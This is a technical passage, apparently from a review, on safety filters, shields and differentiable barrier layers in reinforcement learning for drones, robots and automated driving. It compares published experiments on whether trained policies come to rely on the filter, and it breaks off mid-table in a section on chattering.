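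The filter uses projection with lookahead. At each step, it searches for a sequence of 20 actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The sequence must respect the limits throughout and end in a region where a simple controller can keep the drone safe from then on. The drone executes the first action, and then the filter searches again. The search allows for a bounded error in the filter's model of the drone.

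Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to ordinary training. They filtered actions during training and stored each proposed action with the reward earned by the executed action. They subtracted a penalty for corrections, equal to α times the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions. They also started episodes only from states the filter could certify as safe, since a drone that begins near a limit at high speed may exceed it whatever the filter does. They tried every combination of these changes, and using all three gave the highest return and the fewest violations during training.

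The table compares that full version with controllers trained without a filter, some with a fixed penalty for each violation. The reward for each step is 1 if the drone is exactly where it should be and about 0.14 if it is a meter away, and the maximum return is 250.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
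| no filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The controller trained with α = 1 scored highest of all with the filter on but only 31 out of 250 with it off, so without the filter it spent most of the flight far from the path. It had learned to rely on the filter. This reliance can't be detected from the score with the filter on, because the controller trained with α = 10 scored almost the same and kept its score when the filter was off.

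With the filter off, every version of the drone broke the limits, even where the scores matched, though this happened less often as α rose. At α = 10, the standard deviation of the returns also grew from 14 to 50, which suggests that some flights went badly wrong. Raising α to 100 reduced it to 19 but lowered the return by about 8 points.

In the braking example, any penalty above zero made a planner with good timing stop relying on the layer. In the drone experiment, weights of 0.1 and 1 were too small. One likely reason is that the rotor thrusts of such a light drone are small numbers, and squaring a correction makes it smaller still. The right weight depends on the units of the action, so α = 10 doesn't indicate what weight would suit a car whose corrections are in m/s².

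Controllers trained without the filter saw their return fall from 222 to 200 when it was switched on, because they had learned to fly outside the limits and the filter kept interrupting them. A penalty for violations recovered almost half of that loss. The best filter-trained controller scored only 3.8 points more than the best one trained without the filter, and the standard deviation was about 14 for both. For a developer who intends to keep the filter on, training with it therefore improved final performance on this task only slightly.

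The filter made a much bigger difference during training, where it cut violations from most steps to about one in 450. That matters a great deal if the training takes place on a real vehicle. The filtered version also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, but each step took five times as long to compute, so it needed about twice the computing time overall.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then took controllers trained in simulation and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie, with the filter on. These were the study's only hardware tests, and a small drone is quite different from a car. The controller trained with the filter and α = 1 had an average return of 316. Controllers trained without the filter averaged 264 with no penalty and 312 with a penalty of 1 per violation. But the α = 1 controller's commands changed 39% faster than those of the penalized controller, a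 sign of jerkier flying. With α = 10, the gap shrank to 7%, but the return fell to 306. No filter-trained controller beat the penalized one on both return and smoothness. The paper reports no real flights of the filter-trained controllers with the filter off.

They don't regard reliance on the filter as a problem, because they assume that the filter always stays on. If so, α = 1 is the right choice. For a car whose filter might fail or miss an obstacle, α = 10 looks much better, since it lowers return by only 3.4 points.

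### Policies trained for a filter that stays on

Recent work on robots also supports using the same filter in training and deployment. *FAITH* (2026) learns its filter from data instead of deriving it from a rule, and trains a PPO policy in an environment that includes the filter. Removing the filter from the policy's training lowered the return because PPO no longer adapted to the corrections. Safety also got slightly worse, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions.

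In a second test, *FAITH* froze a finished filter and trained a new PPO policy under it. This is closer to training under driving rules, which also stay fixed while the planner learns. The new policy performed about as well as the original, with safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in the two environments. A policy can evidently adapt to a filter that was finished before its training began.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive touchdown game, where an opponent can exploit a robot's weaknesses. Its filter searches for the certified action closest to the one the policy proposes, and uses a learned fallback if it finds none. During training, the policy experiences the consequences of each override and learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. The same filter stays on after training, which the paper calls critical to the method. The filtered-MDP theorem of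 Oh and colleagues has the same condition. Good results with the filter on don't show how the policy would play without it.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Filters also differ in how they correct an action, which affects how often a trained policy needs correcting. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, replacement drew a random action from the safe set, and projection took the safe action nearest to the agent's choice. Masking rescaled the agent's full range of actions to fit inside the safe range. If the full range is −4 to 4 and the safe range is −1 to 1, an action of 2 becomes 0.5.

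This kind of masking requires both ranges to have the same center, which rarely happens in traffic. For example, if a car must brake at 2 m/s² or harder, its safe range lies entirely on the braking side. Masking is much easier when the planner picks from a short list such as faster, slower and change lane, because the layer can remove the unsafe options.

Krasowski and colleagues ran each combination of method and algorithm with ten seeds. On the simulated quadrotor, no agent with a safety layer broke a limit, while agents without one continued to do so even after their training had converged. Replacement, the best method on average, also intervened significantly less often than projection. (They also report a rate for masking, but it measures the size of the safe range, so it isn't comparable.)

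The difference may come from how much a correction hurts the agent's task performance. Projection substitutes the safe action nearest to the agent's proposal, while replacement substitutes a random safe action, which is usually worse for the task. Replacement therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to avoid unsafe proposals. The strict layer in the braking example had a similar effect when it braked so early that holding speed no longer benefited the agent.

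Projection also leaves the system at the edge of the safe set, where fewer safe actions remain at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, there can be almost no safe actions left, and small numerical errors become dangerous. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that future layers could project to a point inside the edge, at a distance the system learns. The override would then include a safety margin, but the planner could still propose unsafe actions.

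The experiments also compared ways of recording the corrected actions. Adding a penalty for each intervention worked best under both replacement and projection and led to the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action helped under projection but did harm under replacement, probably because a random replacement is often an action the policy would hardly ever have chosen.

The choice of which action to record mattered most for PPO, which is on-policy. When Krasowski and colleagues tested trained continuous PPO agents on the pendulum with projection, those trained on executed actions still needed correction in 76% of steps, while those trained on proposed actions needed almost none. For TD3 and DQN, which are off-policy, the rate was practically zero either way. A developer who records the wrong action can therefore end up with a planner that depends on the layer most of the time, even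 if the filter and the reward are sensible.

Krasowski and colleagues tested their trained agents with the safety layer on. For most of the pendulum agents, this is close to testing with the layer off, because its intervention rate rounded to zero over 30 test episodes. On the quadrotor, where projection intervened more than replacement, only a test with the layer off would show what the agents do alone.

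An agent can also take the filter into account without training under it. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, attach a shield to an agent that has already learned to cross a grid. They note that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can cause chattering or leave the agent stuck. Their shield instead checks whether the agent's plan stays safe for the next several steps. If it doesn't, the shield simulates the results of its own corrections and updates a temporary copy of the agent's action values.

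The agent can then choose a detour early instead of repeatedly triggering the same correction. The original values do not change, so the agent cannot learn to rely on the shield. However, the argument that the method finds the best safe path assumes a static environment, and other road users move.

### A drifting car whose corrections shrank

In *FAITH* and on the drone, a policy trained under a filter adapted to it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a simulated car that drifts around a curve at about 60 km/h. Every 0.1 seconds, the planner outputs the curvature the car should follow and an estimate of the road's friction. The filter adjusts only the curvature, to keep the car within 1.5 m of the path and within 0.2 radians of the right heading over the next ten steps.

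Zhou and colleagues show the planner's proposed curvature and the filtered curvature for three training episodes. In the early episode, the filter changed the proposals heavily, but the car still drifted so far from the path that the episode ended. In the middle episode, the corrections were smaller, and in the late one, the planner's output was smooth and needed little correction. They interpret this as the planner learning to act safely by itself.

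Training did not penalize corrections. The algorithm, DDPG, stored the proposed action with the reward that followed the filtered action, so it had no direct signal that a correction had occurred. Something else must have caused the corrections to shrink, and several features of the setup could be responsible.

The most important is probably the reward, whose main part is

$$r = -\arctan\big(|e| + \lambda\,|\Delta\psi|\big)$$

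where *e* is the distance from the path, Δψ is the heading error and λ is 10. The filter limits exactly these two quantities. The reward is highest when both are zero, which is the middle of the safe region, and an extra penalty applies once *e* reaches 1.5 m, the filter's own limit. If the car's low-level controller can't find a solution for the planned curvature and friction, the reward is −100 instead. In the terms of constrained optimization, the constraint is inactive at the best policy. The drone's reward pulled it across its limit, but this car's reward pulls it away from the limit, so a planner that simply gets better at its task will need less correction. A reward for speed or progress might well have had a different effect.

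The filter was also far from perfect. Early in training, poor proposals still caused large errors and ended the episode early, so the planner could learn that they were bad. A filter that rescued every episode would have hidden more of this feedback.

Random exploration also declined, because Zhou and colleagues add noise to the planner's actions and reduce it as training goes on. If the reduction applies at every step, 3,000 full-length episodes would bring the noise down to about 7% of its starting level. Some of the filter's early corrections may have been responses to this noise. Others may have been smoothing, because the filter penalizes changes in curvature and limits their size. It can therefore alter a jerky proposal that would have kept the car on the path.

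Running the filter in the background while a planner trains without its corrections would show how much the filter would have changed the planner's output at each stage. If those hypothetical corrections shrank at the same rate as the real ones do with the filter on, training under the filter would have contributed little to the improvement. Zhou and colleagues trained a planner without the filter, but they compare only its rewards and driving errors.

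In that comparison, the planner with the filter had a 26% smaller average distance from the path and a 42% smaller average heading error. The filter was still on during this test, so the figures reflect both what the planner learned and what the filter corrected. Zhou and colleagues suggest that engineers could remove the filter after enough training to save computing time, but they report no test of the filter-trained planner without it. The behavior of the drone controller with α = 1 is a good reason to run that test before removing the filter.

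### Highway driving and small-scale racing

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees and listed 18 under automated driving. Only two of the 18 included physical experiments. One, by Kochdumper and colleagues, used projection based on reachability analysis, which computes every state the vehicle could reach. They penalized the agent for corrections, and tested the method on simulated highways and a small-scale F1TENTH race car.

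Two of the driving papers compare masking with projection, with mixed results. Brosowsky and colleagues found that a planner learned adaptive cruise control slightly faster with masking. Wang found that a planner reached its goal less often with masking, but the masked planner could choose from only three actions, which may explain the difference.

A safety check can determine whether a highway planner learns a decent policy. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares a form of Q-learning with and without a check that looks a short time ahead. Over 200 rounds of training, the agent without the check never learned a decent policy and always crashed. The agent with the check averaged a reward of −0.025 per decision, close to the maximum of zero. In denser traffic, it drove much like a standard car-following model, presumably because it had little room to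 do anything else.

The benefit is smaller when the unshielded planner can also learn the task. *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) compares connected vehicles trained to change lanes with and without shields. In light traffic, the shielded vehicles reached high rewards after 13,200 episodes and the unshielded vehicles after 19,800. In the other traffic condition, the shielded vehicles found their best policy after 16,200 episodes and the unshielded vehicles after 18,400. The shielded vehicles' rewards also varied less between runs.

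Both papers compare agents trained under different conditions, so neither measures how much an agent relies on the shield. A highway planner that has learned to judge gaps could produce the same reward curve as one that requests lane changes regardless of the gap and relies on the shield to block the unsafe ones.

The supervisor in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) could cause action aliasing among discrete actions, where different proposed actions lead to the same result. It predicts whether nearby human drivers are about to change lanes and estimates where they and the automated car will be a short time later. If a lane change looks unsafe, the supervisor keeps the car in its lane. A training record of proposed actions would then show the same result for "change lane" and "stay in lane", unless the designers added a penalty for the refused request.

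Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, use up to 11 small Q-learning networks for lane keeping and lane changing in the CARLA simulator. A safe-distance rule determines which of them to activate. They chose this arrangement to avoid the jolts that can occur when a system switches between a learned planner and a conventional controller.

Their safe distance resembles the one in RSS, but it assumes that the follower brakes at its maximum and doesn't accelerate during its reaction time. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s², the base-case speeds and reaction time give a distance of 10 m, compared with 43.2 m under RSS. A planner that kept only this distance would be following very closely.

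Yan and colleagues report large improvements in safety and efficiency over other methods in random two-lane traffic. The distance rule that switches between the networks also shapes the reward, which encourages the networks to follow the rule even without the switching. This makes it hard to say how much the switching contributed. Testing with the filter off is also complicated, because the rule determines which network drives. A fair test would need another way to choose between the networks, or a single network trained to imitate the whole system and then tested alone.

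## Training experiments with differentiable safety layers

A differentiable safety layer is part of the planner's own network, unlike the filter in the drone and drifting-car experiments, which was part of the environment. The training signal therefore passes back through each correction. Even so, the planner often gets no signal to make safe proposals by itself in the situations where the layer steps in.

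### Control barrier functions

A layer of this kind needs a safety rule in the form of a limit on the action, and most of the driving work gets one from a control barrier function. This is a function *b*(*x*) of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. If the vehicle moves according to *dx*/*dt* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the action, the layer allows only actions that satisfy

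$$\nabla b(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big) + p\,b(x) \ \ge\ 0$$

The first term is the rate at which *b* changes, and the positive number *p* plays the same role as α in the earlier example with the 43.2 m limit. A vehicle that starts inside the safe region therefore stays there, as long as the model of its motion is right and the condition holds at every instant.

Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, apply this to a car that must keep a headway of φ = 1.8 seconds. With a gap *z*, the car's own speed *v* and the leading car's speed *v_f*, the barrier function is *b* = *z* − φ*v*, and the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

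$$\varphi\,u \ \le\ v_f - v + p\,(z - \varphi v)$$

(The paper prints the two speeds in the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since that version would let a car accelerate harder the faster it was closing in.)

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m. The rule requires 36 m, so the slack is 9 m. With *p* = 0.4 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 0.4 × 9 / 1.8 = 2 m/s². With *p* = 0.2 the limit is 1 m/s², and with *p* = 1 it is 5 m/s². The required headway is the same in all three cases, but *p* determines how early the layer intervenes.

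The difference is larger when the leading car is slow. If the leading car travels at 10 m/s and the follower holds 20 m/s, the layer starts braking when 25 m of slack remains with *p* = 0.4, but only when 5 m remains with *p* = 2. If the follower then brakes no harder than it must, its braking peaks at about 1.7 m/s² with *p* = 0.4 and 3.4 m/s² with *p* = 2.

### Differentiating the nearest safe action

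With the limit in place, the layer solves a small optimization problem at each time step. For a proposed acceleration *a* and a limit *c*, it looks for the executed acceleration *â* that minimizes ½(*â* − *a*)² subject to *â* ≤ *c*. The KKT conditions for this problem are *â* − *a* + λ = 0 and λ(*â* − *c*) = 0, along with λ ≥ 0 and the limit itself. Differentiating the two equations shows how the solution moves when the proposal or the limit changes slightly:

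$$d\hat a + d\lambda = da, \qquad \lambda\,(d\hat a - dc) + (\hat a - c)\,d\lambda = 0$$

If the proposal is below the limit, λ is zero, and the equations reduce to *dâ* = *da*. The executed action then changes one for one with the proposal. If the proposal is above the limit, *â* − *c* is zero instead, and the equations reduce to *dâ* = *dc*. The executed action now moves with the limit and doesn't depend on the proposal at all. With a limit of 2 m/s²:

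| Proposed acceleration | Executed acceleration | Multiplier λ | Gradient through the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 0 | 1 |
| 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 1 | 0 |
| 9 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 7 | 0 |

The last two rows are a case of action aliasing, because the car does the same thing after either proposal. The zeros in the last column stop the planner from learning to propose something better. Suppose that accelerating at 1 m/s² would be best, and that the critic values an executed action *â* at −(*â* − 1)². At 2 m/s² the slope of this value is −2, so accelerating less would raise the value. But training multiplies this slope by the gradient through the layer, which gives −2 × 0 = 0. A planner that proposes 3 m/s² therefore keeps proposing it, and the car keeps accelerating at 2 m/s², whereas a planner that starts at 1.9 m/s² receives the full gradient and moves to 1 m/s².

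A real planner outputs several numbers, so the gradient is a matrix, called the Jacobian. If the layer limits acceleration but leaves steering alone, the Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is rank-deficient, so it loses at least one direction of change. The planner can still learn to steer better, but it learns nothing about its excessive acceleration. If steering also reaches its limit, every entry is zero. When a single rule limits a combination of the two, the planner loses the part of the signal that points straight back toward the safe set.

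### Safeguarding the policy or the environment

Most of what is known about this problem comes from Markgraf and colleagues, who compared a projection in the environment with the same projection in the policy. They proved that both have the same best achievable return, assuming that every state the agent can reach has at least one safe action and that the agent can propose every safe action. The safe actions must also form a convex set, so that each proposal has exactly one nearest safe action. Under these assumptions, the same network weights produce the same driving in both arrangements, because each state leads to the same proposal and the same executed action.

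Convexity is a substantial assumption in traffic. When a stopped car blocks the middle of the road, steering left or right may be safe while everything in between is not. The safety layer can then send two nearly identical proposals to opposite sides of the car. Markgraf and colleagues call the assumption mild because designers usually approximate the safe set with a convex one anyway, but here that approximation would rule out one of the two ways around the car.

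For some algorithms, it makes no difference, even during training, whether the safety layer is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements give exactly the same weight updates for A2C, an actor-critic method with a stochastic policy and a critic that values only states. A2C's update depends on how likely the policy was to make the proposal and never uses the derivative of the projection. PPO, which trained the drone, also uses a stochastic policy and normally has this kind of critic, but the proof doesn't cover its additional features.

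The difference appears with deterministic policies, where the signal has to pass through the layer. In the environment version, researchers usually address aliasing by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each correction. This doesn't work in the policy version, because the reward signal is still multiplied by the same zero gradient. Researchers instead add the squared-distance penalty directly to the planner's training loss. In one dimension, this penalty is proportional to λ², so it grows with the overshoot, which isn't visible in the executed action.

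This correction loss brings a proposal of 3 m/s² down toward 2 but no lower, and it depends only on the current correction. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a penalty critic, a second network that estimates the total of future corrections after a given proposal. Accelerating at 2 m/s² may need no correction now but several over the next few seconds. The penalty critic can learn this, so it can move proposals into the interior of the safe set.

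They tested both remedies on four simulated tasks, none of which involves a car. A pendulum and a quadrotor had to stay balanced, a point mass called the seeker had to reach a goal behind obstacles, and a controller had to run a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives the average return for TD3, which uses a deterministic policy, with the average number of interventions per episode in brackets. Each remedy appears with the weight that gave the best return.

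| Task | Environment | Environment, with penalty | Policy | Policy, with correction loss | Policy, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −13.2 (0.03) | −10.5 (4.1) | −8.1 (1.3) | −7.5 (16.5) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −49.3 (193) | −44.3 (135) |
| Seeker | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −51.3 (82) | −26.1 (44) | −31.0 (43) |
| Building | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −26.5 (23) | −13.6 (16) | −12.6 (12) |

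Building the layer into the policy without a remedy gave clearly worse returns on three of the four tasks, and several training runs never converged. When a remedy was added, this approach matched or beat the penalized environment version on all four tasks, according to the paper's statistical tests. Returns varied a lot around these averages, with standard deviations near 20 for the seeker.

The correction loss did best on the seeker task, where an obstacle always blocks the direct route and the best safe action is usually at the edge of the safe set. The penalty critic did better on the other tasks, where the best action is more often inside the set. A planner whose reward favors a 30 m gap when the safety layer requires at least 43.2 m resembles the seeker, so the correction loss would probably be enough to make its proposals meet the limit. Neither the correction loss nor the penalty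 critic would give the planner a reason to keep a lasting margin beyond that limit.

A penalty can also increase interventions and lower the return. Without a penalty, A2C on the seeker averaged 57 interventions per episode and a return of −19.5. With a penalty weight of 1, every episode had 100 interventions and the average return fell to −50.2. The agent may have stopped reaching the goal and spent whole episodes pushing against an obstacle's limit.

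Training through the layer took roughly 4 to 12 times as long as treating it as part of the environment. The slowdown was smallest for the seeker because its safety check was the simplest, so it may be larger in traffic, where a check may involve many road users. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) also warns that projection layers can make training much slower and use more memory.

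### BarrierNet and learned barrier parameters

The layers in those four tasks had fixed rules. Xiao and colleagues designed BarrierNet to learn part of the rule, because they were concerned that a barrier function with a fixed *p* often keeps a vehicle much farther from obstacles than necessary. The network takes the current situation as input and outputs a reference control, which is its proposal, and a value of *p*. The layer then finds the control closest to the reference that satisfies the barrier condition with that *p*. Training compares the result with a teacher's control and adjusts all the learned parts together.

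The guarantee still holds in theory, because any positive *p* that varies smoothly keeps *b* from becoming negative. But when the layer overrides the proposal, the training signal now goes to *p* instead of the proposal. In the car-following case with 9 m of slack, the limit is 5*p* m/s², which is also the executed acceleration during an override. If the network proposes 3.5 m/s² and the teacher accelerates at 3, training raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, loosening the layer's margin until the executed acceleration matches the teacher's.

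If the teacher accelerates at only 1 m/s², training lowers *p* to 0.2, which makes the layer stricter. The car then copies the teacher perfectly, but the network still proposes 3.5 m/s², so the planner now relies completely on the layer to reduce its acceleration.

In their first driving test, Xiao and colleagues simulated cars merging from two roads into one. A small network received the positions and speeds of the car and the one in front of it. One teacher was an optimal controller that balanced travel time against energy use and stayed at the 1.8-second limit from about six seconds into the run. The other was a more cautious controller that never reached the limit. They trained ten models with each teacher.

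With the cautious teacher, all ten BarrierNets kept the required headway throughout, but with the optimal teacher the headway sometimes fell slightly below 1.8 seconds. Networks without the layer varied much more and sometimes broke the rule with either teacher. The learned *p* fell when the barrier condition became active, which made the layer stricter. This is consistent with the layer compensating for poor proposals, although the paper doesn't report the proposals separately.

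The small violations occur because the layer solves its problem at intervals, and nothing enforces the condition in between. The layer allows a car to use up roughly *p* × *b* meters of slack per second, so with steps of 0.1 seconds, any *p* above 10 could take the car past the limit in a single step. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend against training on data from the edge of the safe set, where these errors matter most. This advice rules out teachers that drive as efficiently as the rule permits.

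They also trained a simulated wheeled robot to pass an obstacle. A version with fixed barrier parameters swung much wider than the teacher, while BarrierNet followed the teacher's path closely. They point out that BarrierNet won't necessarily pass close to the obstacle, because its distance depends on the demonstrations. This learned margin therefore has the same weakness as other margins learned by imitation.

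### Driving from camera images

In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) attached BarrierNet to a network that drives from a front camera. The network estimates the car's position in the lane, the location of any obstacle, and the car's speed and steering angle. It derives a reference control from the speed and steering estimates and also outputs the barrier parameters. BarrierNet then produces the final acceleration and steering rate. They trained all of these parts together on about 400,000 images generated from two hours of real driving.

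The obstacle rule covers each obstacle with a disk of radius *r* and keeps the car's center outside it:

$$b = \Delta s^2 + (d - d_{\text{obs}})^2 - r^2$$

where Δ*s* is the distance to the obstacle along the road, and *d* and *d*_obs are the sideways positions of the car and the obstacle. Acceleration changes speed first and position only later, so this rule needs two barrier conditions, one on top of the other:

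$$\psi = \frac{db}{dt} + p_1 b, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} + p_2\,\psi \ \ge\ 0$$

The network learned both *p*₁ and *p*₂. They changed as the car approached an obstacle and became steadier again afterwards, but two trained models showed quite different patterns. The margin that such a layer leaves may therefore vary between training runs, even with the same rule and teacher.

The main tests used VISTA, a simulator that generates new views from recorded drives:

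| Model | Crash rate | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|
| no barrier layer | 0.53 | 0.43 m |
| barrier layer, obstacle located by camera | 0.28 | 0.55 m |
| barrier layer, true obstacle position | 0.03 | 0.61 m |

The layer cut crashes by almost half, and giving it the obstacle's true position prevented most of the remaining crashes. Crashes rose especially sharply when the network misjudged the obstacle's sideways position, because this error can make the layer steer to the wrong side. An override layer with its own sensors could catch such a mistake, but here the proposal and the safety check depend on the same network.

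The layer's problem can also have no solution during training, because the barrier may require more braking or steering than the car allows. To avoid this, Xiao and colleagues relaxed the control limits in training and restored them for testing. They also required the teacher to respect both the barrier and the control limits, which should keep the network away from such situations. But in principle, a network trained this way could come to depend on corrections that the real car can't carry out.

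The researchers also drove a full-size Lexus on a snowy test site, mostly with virtual obstacles. In one example, the models with and without the layer both avoided the obstacle, but the model with the layer left more room. In the other, the reference control failed to avoid the car ahead, and the layer corrected that control. These examples are individual drives and don't provide crash rates, so they mainly show that the system can run on a real car.

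### Multiple barrier layers and recent driving models

Xiao, Wang and Rus (2024), in *ABNet*, use several BarrierNets side by side, each of which can concentrate on a different part of the image, such as the left or right lane boundary. The executed action is a weighted average of their outputs. If every layer outputs an acceleration below 2 m/s², so does the average, so the combination is as safe as its parts. They tested it in VISTA with a single obstacle on the road:

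| Model | Crashed | Passed the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| no safety layer | 6% | 94% |
| one layer, fixed barrier parameters | 4% | 39% |
| BarrierNet | 3% | 33% |
| ABNet | 0% | 100% |

BarrierNet halved the crash rate, largely by braking hard and stopping in front of the obstacle. ABNet learned to steer around it instead. If crashes were the only measure, BarrierNet would look like a modest improvement, as HACO's stationary car did.

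BarrierNet still crashed in 3% of runs despite its formal guarantee. Xiao and colleagues attribute the crashes to badly learned barrier parameters, which made the errors between time steps serious. This is the clearest sign in the driving experiments that a safety layer can learn parameters that weaken its protection. But the version with fixed parameters crashed slightly more often, so learning the parameters was not worse overall.

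The margin lost with learned parameters is easier to see in two robot tasks from the same paper. On its measure of conservativeness, where higher values mean more unused room, a mobile robot scored 47.8 with fixed parameters and 8.0 with BarrierNet, and a robot arm scored 6.0 and 0.7. Both robots stayed within the safety constraints with either method. Reducing the unused room was the goal, but it also leaves less protection against errors.

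More recent designs are meant to make these layers more efficient or able to handle more rules. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the barriers into a closed-form model in a revised version of *ABNet* that keeps the same short name. They criticize existing safe-learning methods as inefficient and hard to train. *PoSafeNet* (2026) applies several safety constraints one after another, tries more than one order, and blends or selects among the results. This could suit driving, where avoiding a pedestrian may have to take priority over staying in the lane.

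In *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026), a barrier filter had a small benefit that is hard to interpret. Over five laps of an unfamiliar track, the racing network averaged 0.4 collisions per lap without the filter and 0.2 with it, a difference of one collision. With the filter, lap times rose only from 40.4 to 40.6 seconds, but the average steering rate more than doubled.

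Some end-to-end driving models use a filter that needs no gradient. In *AXE*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a closed-loop driving challenge, a model that scores a fixed list of candidate trajectories for collisions, staying on the road and progress. A filter based on object detection and a map of the drivable area removes candidates likely to cause a crash or leave the road, and the car follows the highest-scoring one left. Since the filter removes bad trajectories instead of altering them, it doesn't turn different proposals into the same trajectory. But choosing the highest-scoring remaining candidate can still favor trajectories that the filter passed by mistake, as with the two merging gaps.

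### Whether joint training prevents reliance

The A2C results show that joint training does not always prevent a planner from relying on the safety layer. If training through the layer and training with the layer in the environment produce identical weights, the planner relies on the layer equally in both cases. On the pendulum, A2C without a remedy averaged 170 interventions per episode under both arrangements.

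The intervention counts for deterministic policies also suggest reliance on the layer. Without a remedy, the quadrotor policy with a built-in layer needed about 200 corrections per episode, apparently one at nearly every step. The correction loss raised its return from −66.3 to −49.3, but the layer still intervened 193 times per episode. Even with their best-scoring remedies, the jointly trained policies needed more corrections than the penalized environment version on three of the four tasks. On the seeker task, they needed about half as many. Markgraf and colleagues don't report how any of these policies perform with the layer off, so the consequences of any reliance weren't measured.

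In the camera-based driving tests, the final control moved away from the reference control when the car came close to an obstacle. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the safety guarantee and add that avoiding it would require better reference controls. The gap is a bad sign about how much the planner relies on its layer, because the network still proposed unsafe controls in the situations that mattered most. The crash rate of 0.53 doesn't show what would have happened if the car had followed those proposals, since it appears to come from a separate model trained without the layer.

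Their training did include a partial safeguard, because it compared both the final output and the network's own speed and steering estimates with the teacher's. In the car-following example, a comparison like this would pull the proposal from 3.5 m/s² toward the teacher's 1 m/s², even while the layer is overriding it. Training that scores only the final output would not correct the proposal in this case. A developer who wants a planner that can drive without its layer should therefore score the proposal too.

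Another option is to use the safety filter as a teacher and leave it out of the finished network. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) softens a one-step-ahead filter so that gradients can pass through it. The racing policy learns from two experts at once, one that drives fast and one that keeps it within the constraints.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between imitation and safety correction. After each step of imitating an expert racing controller, the policy takes one to eight steps toward the filter's corrections of its own proposals. The filter checks 57 candidate actions around each proposal. It accepts one only if the car could take it, then brake and steer back to the centerline without leaving a slightly narrowed track. Because the filter checks a list of candidates,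 the safe set need not be convex.

The final policies drive without the filter, from 120 starting positions per training run and for up to 12 laps each. A policy that had learned to rely on the filter's corrections would run off the track in this test.

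## Measured margins and abrupt corrections

Running a policy without its filter shows whether the policy relies on corrections. But to see how much room the policy leaves, or how roughly the vehicle moves while a filter is correcting it, researchers have to record gaps, accelerations and steering throughout a drive.

### Measuring how close a planner drives

The most direct measure of margin is the actual gap divided by the gap the rule requires, so a car exactly at the limit scores 1. Another common measure is time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The two measures can lead to very different conclusions about the same gap. In this table, the following car drives at 20 m/s, and the required gap is the RSS distance with the base-case values.

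| Leader's speed | Gap | Required gap | Ratio | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 43.3 m | 43.2 m | 1.00 | no limit |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 43.2 m | 0.23 | no limit |
| 15 m/s | 43.3 m | 54.1 m | 0.80 | 8.7 s |
| 15 m/s | 10 m | 54.1 m | 0.18 | 2.0 s |

The car in the second row is tailgating, but its time to collision is infinite because both cars travel at the same speed. A benchmark that penalized only times below one second would penalize none of the four rows. A planner tuned on that score could therefore follow much closer than the RSS limit allows without losing a point.

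Averages can also mislead. A planner that spends half its time at 43.3 m and half at 80 m has an average gap of about 62 m, which looks generous. The distribution of the ratio is more useful, as is a summary of it such as the share of time a car spends within 5% of the limit. A spike just above 1 suggests that the rule sets the gap, while a cluster farther out suggests that something in the reward or the training data does.

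The merging cars trained with BarrierNet are an example of the second kind, since their margin depended on which teacher they had copied.

A reward can also set a gap directly. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) rewards the planner most for keeping a time gap of 1.5 seconds at high speed and a distance of about 2 m at low speed. At 20 m/s the target is 30 m, so without an override the gaps should cluster there. An RSS layer with the base-case values would make them cluster at 43.2 m instead, as in the constrained-optimization example with the same preferred gap.

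### How chattering arises

A planner held at the limit may not drive smoothly there. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes among its comparison systems a simple RSS safeguard that brakes at 4 m/s², the car's maximum, whenever the gap is shorter than required. Suppose a layer like this checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, using the base-case values, and the planner always proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² because it targets a 30 m gap. The lead car drives at a steady 20 m/s.

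| Time | Speed | Gap | Required gap | Executed acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 20.0 m/s | 43.8 m | 43.2 m | +1 m/s² |
| 0.1 s | 20.1 m/s | 43.8 m | 43.7 m | +1 m/s² |
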